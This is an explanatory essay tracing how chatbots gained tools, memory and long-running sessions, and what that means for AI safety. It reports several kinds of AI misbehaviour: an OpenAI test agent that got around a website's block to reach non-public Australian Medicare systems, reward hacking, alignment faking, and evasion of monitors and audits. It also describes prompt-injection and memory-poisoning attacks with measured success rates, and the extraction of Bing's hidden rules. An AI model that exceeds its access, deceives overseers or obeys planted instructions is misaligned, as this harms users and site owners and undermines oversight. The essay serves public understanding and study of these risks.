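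Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is less hopeful about the remedies but gives a similar account of the cause. It blames most current misbehaviour on poor incentives in reinforcement learning, particularly on tasks that are hard to check. If a grader can't tell finished work from work that looks finished, the model gets the same reward for either. The author does not think the models have coherent goals of their own or sabotage their work intentionally, and suspects something more like "subconscious" drives combined with motivated reasoning. The author still expects the problem to be catastrophic eventually if nobody solves it, and says techniques such as inoculation prompting have not overcome it in practice.

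Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned", and the Redwood author disagrees. But both trace misbehaviour to what developers reward after pretraining, and the claim that a model "only predicts text" leaves out that part of training.

In a December 2025 preprint, researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside internet address and in effect opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. LawZero cites this as an example of "implicit agency", a tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own. By itself, this single incident can't show how common such behaviour is or which stage of training was responsible.

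### Hubinger on long tasks

Hubinger thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning mostly selects a character the pretrained model could already imitate. This gives Filan's objection a new form, because training can turn one of the many characters a model can predict into its usual one. Hubinger suspects that the more theatrical misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, comes from characters in fiction about AI. A more capable model could instead imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligent system would behave, and that character might hide its aims better. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 10–15 per cent.

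He gave a 20–25 per cent chance to another route, which needs much more reinforcement learning. He argues that companies stand to make a lot of money from models that can handle long real-world tasks, including the job of a chief executive. Gathering resources and power helps with almost any such task, so training on these tasks rewards it. Doing them well also requires a model to pursue aims consistently over a long period, so enough of this training will probably produce a coherent agent instead of an imitated character. Most coherent agents with long-term goals, whatever those goals were, would have a reason to behave well during training to keep their goals intact until release. Once a model does that, developers can no longer learn its goals from its scores or correct them by rewarding good results.

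Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that developers had not yet done much training of this sort but were moving towards it. He pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small business. Training a model on such a task would select directly for gathering resources and influence. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* goes further and argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning are ruthless by default, because their competence comes from searching for whatever actions achieve the objective.

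The best reply, a comment under Hubinger's post, accepts that companies will train models on long tasks but disputes what follows. Even if most mathematically possible agents would fake good behaviour to protect their goals, developers don't pick agents at random. They start from a model trained on human writing, and if they teach it early on that people may correct its goals, it will probably go on accepting correction. Undoing this would take a great deal of further training. Besides looking at scores, developers can have other models read the model's written reasoning, and they can use tools called probes to look for signs of deception in its internal activity.

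Hubinger agreed that this broadly described current models, and he put the chance of catastrophe by each of his routes below 50%. But he argued that starting with a well-behaved model helps only if well-behaved models can also score highly. If the task rewards seeking power, the models that score well will be those that seek it. He also warned that developers might detect a misaligned model but be unable to repair it, because training it to pass the detector may only teach it to evade the detector. Another participant replied that a model can carry out much less sabotage if it has to keep the sabotage out of its written reasoning.

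The evidence so far fits the reply better than it fits Hubinger's forecast, as he largely accepts. But that evidence comes from models whose work people can still check, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying that this is why alignment is still "on easy mode". The two sides mainly disagree about how much training on long tasks would override what a model learned from human text. Hubinger wants to test this on models that researchers deliberately train to develop the problem under controlled conditions, and he thinks such experiments have only just become possible.

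## How did chatbots come to take actions?

OpenAI connected a language model to the live web in December 2021, almost a year before it released ChatGPT. The system, WebGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that looked things up before answering a question. OpenAI mentioned this browsing model in its August 2022 plan.

### WebGPT and the Wikipedia problem

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop in which software showed a model a written summary containing the question, the text of the current page and a few other details. The model had to reply with one command from a short list, such as search, follow a link, quote a passage, scroll, go back or stop. The software carried out the command, wrote a new summary and ran the model again with only that summary as input. The software ignored any other output but counted it towards a limit on actions, which was 100 in the main tests.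 When the browsing ended, the model received the passages it had quoted and composed an answer.

GPT-3 needed further training to use the browser, because it could not produce commands in the right format. The team trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same tool. They also collected some 21,500 judgments of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a second network to score answers. The resulting system, WebGPT, was already a narrow agent. Its best version produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. In 56 per cent of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those of the people whose recordings it was trained on.

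Nakano and colleagues also warned that if the browser had let the model fill in forms, the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if nobody in the recordings had done this, the model might have stumbled on this form of reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and the higher score would probably have made it more common.

OpenAI's researchers judged the risk from WebGPT "very low", partly because the model could only send queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and follow existing links. They thought a capable enough system might get around these restrictions, but that WebGPT was far too weak to do so. As models improved, they wanted developers to provide stronger proof of safety before giving them web access, even during training. OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that searching and following links "can have side-effects". On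 a badly designed website, following a link may delete something.

Neither reason was likely to last. OpenAI could add to the list of commands whenever it liked, and it was working to make its models more capable. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported on 30 November, the day ChatGPT launched without tools, that John Schulman of OpenAI said the company might within months give it WebGPT's ability to look things up.

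### How a plugin worked

On 23 March 2023, eight days after Altman told ABC News that the model "waits for someone to give it an input", OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT. The plugins added what a language model lacks, a process that carries out the instructions in its text. Twelve outside companies and services had built the first ones, including Expedia, KAYAK, OpenTable, Instacart and Zapier. OpenAI ran two more itself, a web browser and a "code interpreter" that executed programs the model wrote.

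A developer who wanted to connect a service to ChatGPT had to write two documents. One was a specification of the requests the service would accept and the information each required. The other was a manifest, a short file that named the service, linked to the specification and described the service twice, once for people and once for the model. When a user switched the plugin on at the start of a chat, ChatGPT added the plugin's documentation to the prompt, in the model's context window. The model could then use the service by following those instructions, so OpenAI didn't have to train it separately for each company.

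In this invented example of a booking, a restaurant service accepts two kinds of request, `find_tables` and `book_table`.

1. The user switches on the restaurant plugin and types "Book us a table for two near the theatre on Saturday at seven."
2. The context now contains the plugin's documentation and the user's message. The model continues it with `find_tables(area: "theatre", people: 2, time: "Sat 19:00")`.
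3. ChatGPT's software recognises this as a tool call and sends the request to the restaurant service.
4. The service returns the names of three restaurants as text. ChatGPT adds them to the context and runs the model again.
5. The model writes a message listing the restaurants, and the user picks the second.
6. The model writes `book_table(restaurant: 2, people: 2, time: "Sat 19:00")`. ChatGPT sends it on, and the service reserves the table and returns a confirmation number.
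7. The model writes a sentence telling the user that the table is booked.

Only the sixth step changes anything outside the chat, because afterwards nobody else can have the table. The restaurant service could have kept ChatGPT from making the booking by leaving out `book_table` and returning a link for the user to click. What ChatGPT could do therefore depended partly on what each outside company chose to offer.

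The fourth step puts text from an outside company into the same context as the user's instructions. If somebody has hidden an instruction in a restaurant's description, the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection, a danger that a plain chatbot largely avoids.

### The limits at launch, and the objection to plugins

OpenAI wrote that connecting models to tools brought "significant new risks", and it restricted what the tools could do. Its browser could only make GET requests, which ask a website for a page, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI claimed only that this reduced certain risks. The code interpreter ran programs behind a firewall without internet access, in a session that lasted no longer than the chat. Plugins from outside companies could change things in the world, but OpenAI described what they did as "safe, constrained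 actions" taken at a user's explicit request. It first gave access to a small number of paying users and invited developers.

OpenAI had also asked people inside and outside the company to look for ways to abuse plugins. They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information users sent them. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour and to show users when a plugin was operating.

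The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, from the spring of 2023, objected to giving chatbots plugins. One well-known proposal for controlling advanced AI was to keep it in a "box" and let it produce only text, much like the oracle that Armstrong and co-authors had imagined. The newsletter said that plugins "directly" contradicted this proposal and set a precedent that would give later, more capable systems easy access to the world. It also warned that people could attach the same plugins to less safe models, which was a realistic worry because OpenAI hoped its plugin format would lead to an open standard.

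The newsletter overstated its case when it said that language models had originally needed a person to step in before anything happened. That was true of the ChatGPT window but not of OpenAI's API. Plugins made it easy to connect a model to other software, gave the connection a common format and put it in a product for the general public.

OpenAI had published its safeguards before the newsletter appeared, and they answer only part of the criticism. Preventing the browser from submitting forms protects people from a model that might submit a bad one, but it doesn't address the precedent, because OpenAI could lift the restriction for a later, more capable model. To address that concern, OpenAI said it would release access gradually and expand it as it learned from use.

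In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety also blamed competition. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, its rival Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that automates more than 5,000 other applications. The center thought OpenAI had probably put Anthropic under pressure. But Anthropic may have started earlier, since a week is a short time to plan and build such a connection.

### Auto-GPT

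That spring, people outside the AI companies built the loop themselves. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards wrote Auto-GPT, a free program that repeatedly called GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. The user gave it a goal, GPT-4 broke the goal into tasks and put them in order, and Auto-GPT carried them out with tools such as a web browser. Auto-GPT also saved notes outside the model and fed them back to GPT-4, which used them to add tasks or correct earlier ones. The blogger thezvi reported in *On AutoGPT* that it had become the most popular project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A venture capitalist had made a similar program by getting GPT-4 to write the code.

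Auto-GPT worked badly. thezvi wrote that it had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then admitted this wasn't quite fair, because some users found it helpful for market research. It became distracted or confused, got stuck in loops and left work half finished. Most favourable reports described things GPT-4 or Bing could do without it. Somebody also set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. thezvi considered all of this harmless for now, but expected the programs to improve quickly.

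Noah Smith had remarked a few weeks earlier that nobody knew how to give a language model autonomy. Auto-GPT's failures supported him, if he meant the ability to pursue a goal competently. According to thezvi, the writer Sarah Constantin similarly thought that programs like Auto-GPT were not agents in the sense that mattered, because they lacked a proper model of cause and effect and could not hold on to a goal when their understanding of the world changed. She did not expect agents with these abilities in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. thezvi doubted this, and guessed that years of tinkering with the surrounding software could make up for much of what was missing.

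Auto-GPT also showed that a company could achieve little by keeping its own chatbot passive. Hoping that AI systems would not be agents works only "if we don't intentionally turn them into agents", thezvi wrote. People had started doing so within weeks of GPT-4's release. OpenAI could have closed the API or policed how customers used it, but only by giving up many of the uses it was selling.

### How the companies relaxed the limits

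The March 2023 limits applied to ChatGPT, but developers using the API had never had to follow them. Over the next 28 months, OpenAI and Anthropic released products that went beyond each limit.

| Limit on ChatGPT in March 2023 | Product that went beyond it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only invited developers can connect a service | Function calling, June 2023 | Developers connect tools to the model in their own programs |
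| Actions only at a user's explicit request | Function calling, June 2023; ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Developers decide whether to ask the user; users can schedule repeated tasks |
| The browser retrieves pages and submits no forms | Computer use, October 2024; Operator, January 2025 | The model clicks and types |
| Code runs without internet access | Computer use, October 2024; ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Developers supply the computer; OpenAI's own terminal has limited network access |

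OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) offered developers the tool-call format used for the email to Anya. OpenAI had been able to build restrictions into ChatGPT because ChatGPT itself passed on the calls to plugins, but with function calling the customer's program did this, so OpenAI could only recommend restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that in one experiment, text returned by a tool had made a model do something its user had not intended. It said developers could protect their applications by using only trusted tools and by asking the user to confirm before the program sent an email, posted online or bought something.

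Plugins and function calling both required somebody to build a connection to each service. Anthropic removed that requirement on 22 October 2024 with "computer use", a feature that let its model Claude operate a computer through the screen. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how software sends the model a screenshot, and the model works out how many pixels to move the cursor and where to click. The software carries out the action and sends the next screenshot. Anthropic trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised at how quickly it learned to handle others.

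Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) includes a sample instruction to fill out a form with data from the user's computer and the web. Nineteen months earlier, OpenAI had kept its browser from using forms. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that the customer also supplied the computer. The customer could therefore decide whether it had internet access. OpenAI's code interpreter, by contrast, ran on OpenAI's machines.

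Once a model can operate any program on a screen, it can open a bank's website, even if nobody has connected it to the bank or trained it on the site. This seems to weaken Smith's argument that a language model can't reach a bank until somebody builds the connection.

In 2024, Anthropic's new model would probably have done the job badly. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary tasks on a full computer, it completed 14.9 per cent of them, or 22.0 per cent when allowed more steps. People generally score 70 to 75 per cent. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage, and in another it left a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

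Anthropic rated the model at level 2 on its own safety scale, which meant that it needed no stronger protections than Anthropic already had. Anthropic said it was better to release computer use at that stage, while it was still unreliable, and find its problems than to add it later to a model that could do catastrophic harm. thezvi had made much the same case for Auto-GPT.

Companies were already selling agents that wrote software. Replit, for example, used the new model's ability to operate a screen to check applications while Replit Agent was building them. Anthropic said that Replit, Cognition and other early customers were trying out tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. It also reported that the model now solved 49.0 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set drawn from real software projects, up from 33.4 per cent. Coding is well suited to a loop because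 an agent, like a programmer, can run a piece of code, read the error message and try again.

### From a blocked action to a request for permission

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that could use its own web browser to fill out forms and order groceries. OpenAI first offered it to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says that Operator turned AI "from a passive tool to an active participant in the digital ecosystem". This is advertising, but it shows that OpenAI now called the earlier products passive.

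The model behind Operator worked from screenshots, as Anthropic's did, and OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that it scored 38.1 per cent on OSWorld, against 72.4 per cent for people. OpenAI also published results from a few everyday requests. The agent created a shopping list in a to-do application in ten attempts out of ten, but found a suitable house in Seattle in only three. It found a London concert hall for hire in eight attempts out of ten when the prompt spelled out the hours and suggested using the website's filters, and in three when it didn't.

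Operator also had a different kind of safeguard. The 2023 browser had no means of submitting a form, even if its model wrote a command to do so. Operator could submit forms, so the safety of a user's money depended partly on the model's behavior. OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before taking actions with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse banking transactions.

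Training of this kind can fail in ways that a missing function can't. A model may misjudge which actions need permission, or treat an instruction on a web page as permission. It may also have instructions not to ask. One of OpenAI's sample tasks from OSWorld included instructions saying that the model had full authority, that nobody would be watching and that it should not ask for confirmation. OpenAI added other safeguards besides training. Operator blocked many gambling and drug-selling websites, required the user to watch while it worked on email sites, and had a second model that could pause it if something on the screen looked suspicious. In an early internal test, the main model recognised all but one of the attempts at prompt injection. That is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say how many attempts there were, and a single missed attempt can be enough for an attacker.

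ChatGPT itself got these abilities on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a virtual computer on which the model could use two browsers and a terminal, a window for typing commands. The terminal had limited internet access, whereas OpenAI's code interpreter had none in 2023. Users could also schedule a finished task to repeat, such as a report every Monday morning, so they no longer had to request each run.

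The announcement calls this "the first time users can ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web". But OpenAI had announced in March 2023 that plugins would let ChatGPT act on users' behalf, such as by booking flights or ordering food. The claim is correct if "on the web" means operating ordinary websites in a browser, since plugins had used separate connections and Operator had its own site outside ChatGPT. It still makes the change look more sudden than it was, because ChatGPT had been able to take some actions for more than two years.

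OpenAI kept most of Operator's safeguards. ChatGPT would ask before making a purchase, require supervision when it sent an email and refuse to make bank transfers. But OpenAI said the product's "overall risk profile is higher", because it had more tools and would reach more people. It warned that a hidden instruction on a web page could lead the agent to hand over private data or do something harmful on a site where the user had logged in.

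### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When the site blocked some of the information, the agent got around the restriction and reached the systems behind the public pages, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It read non-public files and apparently wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained publicly how it got in.

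OpenAI was testing the agent, which was not a customer's ChatGPT. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes the company as saying that its models were looking for answers to questions about Australia "during an internal evaluation" and "took actions we did not intend". But the website was real, and its owner had not agreed to take part. Other incidents in 2026 also began as tests and reached outside systems.

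The harm seems to have been small. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The Australian government was angrier about the delay in reporting the access. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman directly, and his government set up a task force that will also consider whether anyone committed a crime.

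In 2023, OpenAI had treated retrieving information with a browser as safer than submitting forms. The agent in the Medicare case only needed to retrieve information. Nakano and colleagues came closer to anticipating this case in 2021, when they wrote that reinforcement learning might encourage a model to alter a public website in order to answer a question better. OpenAI has not said whether training explains what happened in Australia.

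## What happened to the claim that chatbots had no memory?

A chatbot that can book a table still can't follow up the next day if it forgets everything when the chat closes. None of the people who called chatbots safe in 2020–2023 relied on this lack of memory, but they could have made a fairly good argument from it. What one person told a stateless chatbot could not affect what it told anyone else. No plan could outlast the session unless a user kept supplying the earlier text. If a conversation went wrong, the user could close it and start again from the same clean state.

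The argument appeared in print later, as a warning about what memory would add. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) writes that an agent can deny everything without remembering particular events in which it took part, but that a deception with many stages requires it to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people. An agent that remembers past safety audits might also learn when they happen and what they cover, and so evade them. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. It deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But the scratchpad worked within one session, so the experiment is better evidence that keeping notes helps an agent deceive than that forgetting between sessions limits deception.

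Restarting a chatbot clears the conversation but doesn't change the network, so similar text can produce the same behaviour again. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, found this in February 2023 while coaxing a moody character called Sydney out of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. When a conversation got stuck, he had to restart completely, and then he brought Sydney back with more prompting.

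### Bing reads about itself

The Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had announced earlier that month, combined an OpenAI language model with web search and kept nothing between sessions. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces a conversation in which a user asked the chatbot whether it remembered their last session. It answered that it stored all its conversations and offered to recall the last one, but produced an empty box.

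Bing's chatbot could still get information about earlier conversations by searching the web. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, persuaded it to print its hidden instructions and posted them on Twitter. He later asked it what it knew about him, and whether protecting its rules from him mattered more than not harming him. Bing searched for his name, found his tweets about the rules, and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". The search results entered the model's context window, just as a stored note about the earlier conversation would have.

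Journalists' reports could reach chatbots the same way. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) describes a test by Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press in which Bing's replies complained about past news coverage of its errors, then insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

The retrieved text doesn't fully explain the hostility. When Thompson also asked Bing about von Hagen, its reply mentioned the same tweets but said they did not bother it and he seemed friendly. Von Hagen had asked it to choose between its rules and his safety, while Thompson began by asking who von Hagen was. Search supplied the facts in both cases, and the wording of the question probably explains much of the difference in tone.

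In a comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the essayist Gwern described Sydney's memory as "externalized". Any later chatbot that searched for news about AI could find descriptions of Sydney, and companies would train new models on the same articles and screenshots. One chatbot's conversations could then affect another model's weights, though only after new training. About a year and a half later, Gwern wrote that people had seen Sydney-like characters in Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot, possibly because of the 2023 material. The cause is hard to establish because the training data also contains plenty of fiction about threatening computers.

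### Two conversations about a birthday card

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in February 2024 without changing its neural network. Willison (2024) found that the hidden text at the start of each conversation now described a tool called `bio`. When the model sent a message to `bio`, ChatGPT's software saved the message and showed it to the model in later conversations.

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent whose toddler loves jellyfish. Suppose the parent mentions this on Monday while asking for ideas for a rainy afternoon. The model writes a tool call to `bio` containing "Has a toddler daughter who loves jellyfish", and the software saves that line under the parent's account. On Friday the parent opens a new chat and asks for help with a birthday card for their daughter. The software gives the model the standard instructions, the saved line and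 the new request, and the model suggests a jellyfish wearing a party hat. If the parent had deleted the line on Thursday, the same model would have received the request without it and might have suggested balloons.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a study of memory in agents, write the general scheme as two operations:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

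The model remains stateless, but the product around it keeps a memory between sessions. Before session $t$, the retrieval operation $\rho$ uses the user's request $x_t$ to select entries $c_t$ from $M_{t-1}$, the memory as it stood after the previous session. On Friday, $c_t$ is the line about jellyfish. After the session, the writing operation $U$ updates the memory with $\tau_t$, the record of what happened.

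### From custom instructions to every past chat

OpenAI had taken a smaller step on 20 July 2023, when it let subscribers write standing instructions for ChatGPT. A third-grade teacher could mention the grade once instead of in every conversation. Willison (2023) reports that another developer got ChatGPT to reveal how this worked. The software inserted the user's text into the prompt with a note that this profile would appear in every conversation.

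OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) presents the feature as a response to complaints about the "friction" of starting each conversation afresh. Its safety paragraph covers users who might save instructions that break OpenAI's rules. It doesn't treat forgetting as a protection users were about to lose.

Microsoft began using past conversations before OpenAI did. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Personalized Answers* reports that in September 2023 Bing Chat began drawing on up to 90 days of a user's history. If someone had used Bing to follow a football team, Bing Chat could mention that the team was playing in a city they planned to visit.

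OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory with a small portion of users on 13 February 2024. It then extended the feature to Plus subscribers outside Europe and South Korea, according to VentureBeat's *How to use ChatGPT's new memory feature, temporary chats and chat history*. Free users had it by 5 September 2024. Custom instructions had contained only what users chose to write down, but memory also let the model save details from a conversation without being asked.

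On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to all of a paying user's past conversations, as well as the saved notes. Free users got a lighter version from 3 June. Commenters on the forum post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* thought it very unlikely that OpenAI was now training a separate model for each user, a possibility some people had wondered about. A personal model would tie each user to particular machines, whereas OpenAI saves money by sending requests to whichever machine is free. After users had tested the feature at length, one commenter concluded that it combined ordinary retrieval of past text with a written summary of the user.

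Anthropic's memory feature for Claude initially worked more like a search engine. Willison confirmed that it gave the model two tools, one of which searched past conversations for relevant text. Claude used the tools only when the user asked, and at that stage Anthropic kept no summary or profile of the user.

Agents also keep records for themselves, as Auto-GPT did in 2023 by saving notes outside the model. By 2026 developers could choose among several free memory systems, and Yang and colleagues tested five. Of these, Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, A-MEM keeps linked notes, and Letta has a core memory that supplies the same context across sessions. These systems receive the results of an agent's tool calls as well as the user's words, so text from a stranger's email or web page can end up in memory.

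### When the stored text is false

Suppose an email falsely states that the user wants every invoice copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might be fooled once, but one that saves the statement as the user's preference may also send every later invoice there, long after the email has left its context window. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

To measure it, Yang and colleagues set up 155 runs, each a series of separate tasks in office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. In 93 of the runs, all the tasks came from a single area. They planted text in a tool result during the first task, then let the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, continue with ordinary work. The table gives the results for those 93 runs when nobody had refined the planted text to make it more effective.

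| Memory system | Text reached memory (% of runs) | Agent retrieved it (% of later tasks) | Agent acted on it (% of later tasks) | Agent acted on it at least once later (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |

Nearly all the systems stored the planted instruction, but they differed much more in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but returns only short facts about how things are related, which can omit the instruction. Mem0 often lost the instruction when it reduced a session to facts.

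The agent acted on the text in 21 to 25 per cent of runs during the first task, while the text was still in front of it. With A-MEM and Memora, it acted on the text later in a much higher share of runs, partly because there were several later tasks. Someone who watched only the first session would have called many of those runs safe.

Yang and colleagues also gave each system about 50 sessions of ordinary chat history before the attack, in runs that mixed all four kinds of task. With every system, the agent then acted on the planted text less often than in the same runs without the history, because the text competed with everything else in memory. It did so in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora, the agent still acted on the text at least once in 45 per cent of runs. Someone who has used an assistant for months may therefore be safer than a new user,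 though how much safer depends on the memory system.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reported stronger effects. Its experiments used documents, web pages and code repositories to get assistants to store invented facts about their users. This worked in up to 99.8 per cent of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95 per cent with Kimi-K2.6. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, compared with 14 to 24 per cent in the runs in the table. Part of this gap may be because the planted memories were about users, and assistants are supposed to act on facts about their users. The higher figures also exclude cases in which the assistant never retrieved the memory.

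*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46 per cent across two agents. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection did not deal with poisoned memory, partly because agents retrieve long-term memories without checking where they came from. All these results come from tests, but Yang and colleagues also cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security team on people manipulating AI memory for profit.

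### Memory without an attacker

Poisoning experiments show that a bad state planted by an outsider can survive a reset. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025) argues that a model could also change through its own notes. It compares a stateless model to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the job. Employers would pay much more for an agent that learns, so the author expects companies to build one.

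Most of what such an agent stores would be harmless, such as the folder where a certain report belongs. But a note can also change how the agent applies its values. If the agent concludes that AI agents are a kind of person and stores that in a note, an instruction to be helpful to people covers more than the developers intended. The author sees no neat way to block notes like this and keep the useful ones, because both come from the same kind of learning.

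The evidence for this is thin. The post mentions chats in which ChatGPT, sometimes under the name Nova, claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and it repeats speculation that the memory feature made such chats more common. The author had not checked the reports, and knew of no agent at the time that directed its own long-term learning. As a practical test, the post proposes giving an agent an existing memory system, letting it run in a simulated text-based world, and seeing whether its beliefs and values shift.

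### What users can delete

People can still limit what a chatbot remembers. ChatGPT's users can read and delete saved notes, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that doesn't use memory or add to it. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not delete the memories ChatGPT saved from it. Users can also turn off the insights ChatGPT draws from past chats. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but Bing's empty box is a reason not to rely on the answer.

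DeChant argues that stored memories are easier to control than anything else an agent knows. Researchers can't yet reliably remove information from a trained network, and an agent with internet access can look up most public facts. But if developers store the agent's own history separately, they can keep it from the agent. Bing was an exception, because its users had published its history on the web.

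DeChant proposes that people should be able to understand an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them. ChatGPT's saved notes meet the first three conditions fairly well but not the last, since the model writes the notes and can remove them when a user asks it to forget something.

Companies may also prefer not to show people what they have stored about them. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who had worked on Bing at Microsoft, on the first version of its memory. The team had planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid them after people took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

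Deleting the original entry may not remove planted text from an agent's memory, because later entries can repeat it. In the runs in the table they often did, for instance because the agent had acted on the text and then recorded what it did. When the text came back in a later task, the retrieved entries included at least one such copy in 18 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the system.

A deployed model's weights still generally stay the same while people use it, but users' content can affect the weights of later models. OpenAI said in 2024 that it might train on this content, including saved memories, unless users opted out, though it excluded business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. Researchers have also built networks in which some layers keep learning during use, and in April 2025 one of these produced a series of *Tom and Jerry* cartoons that spread on Twitter. If a company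 built an assistant this way, what it learned from a user would be stored in the network itself, not in a separate note the user could delete.

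## When did short, user-started sessions give way to long-running ones?

Memory lets a product carry a plan from one session to the next. A company can also let a single session run longer, or have software start one without waiting for the user. Early ChatGPT had neither of these features. They are independent of each other. For example, a program that has a model write a two-line weather report at seven every morning runs only briefly, but no user has to start it.

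Altman, Smith and Krishnan all said that a chatbot waits for a person, but none of them explained why a short run would be safer than a long one. The case is easy enough to make. A model that produces only one reply has little room to carry out a plan with many stages. It also has few chances to go wrong. If each step has a probability $p$ of a harmful mistake, and the steps are independent, then over $n$ steps

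$$P(\text{at least one mistake}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, and steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over a thousand. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or build later steps on it.

In a chat, a person also reads each output before it has any effect, so an exchange of ten messages gives them ten chances to object. Someone who gives an agent an instruction and comes back after a thousand tool calls may have only one chance, after most of the effects have happened.

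For a while, long runs mostly failed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents had more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out single steps. Auto-GPT's loops and half-finished jobs fit that finding. Such failures limit the risk from long runs only as long as models stay bad at long tasks.

### Microsoft's five-turn limit

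In February 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot as a safeguard. The preview had launched without any such limit, and journalists and researchers soon got the chatbot to become "emotional", give away internal information or lose the thread, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone.

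On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, with a question and its reply counting as one turn. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic and clear the context so that the model "won't get confused". Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reports that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and that about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

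Microsoft's limit of five turns a session lasted four days before the company raised it to six, with 60 turns a day. In a post quoted by TipRanks, Microsoft said that it had acted on "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back. About a week after the first cap, it raised the daily limit to 100, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* reports. By mid-March it had raised the session limit to 10 turns and then to 15, the length at which it had first located the problem. The last increase also brought the daily limit to 150 (Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*).

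Microsoft was also changing the model during these weeks, so a 15-turn chat may well have been safer in March than in February. But Microsoft had presented the cap as a fix for confused and rude replies, and never claimed that chats had to be short to be safe, so it had little reason to keep the cap once users complained.

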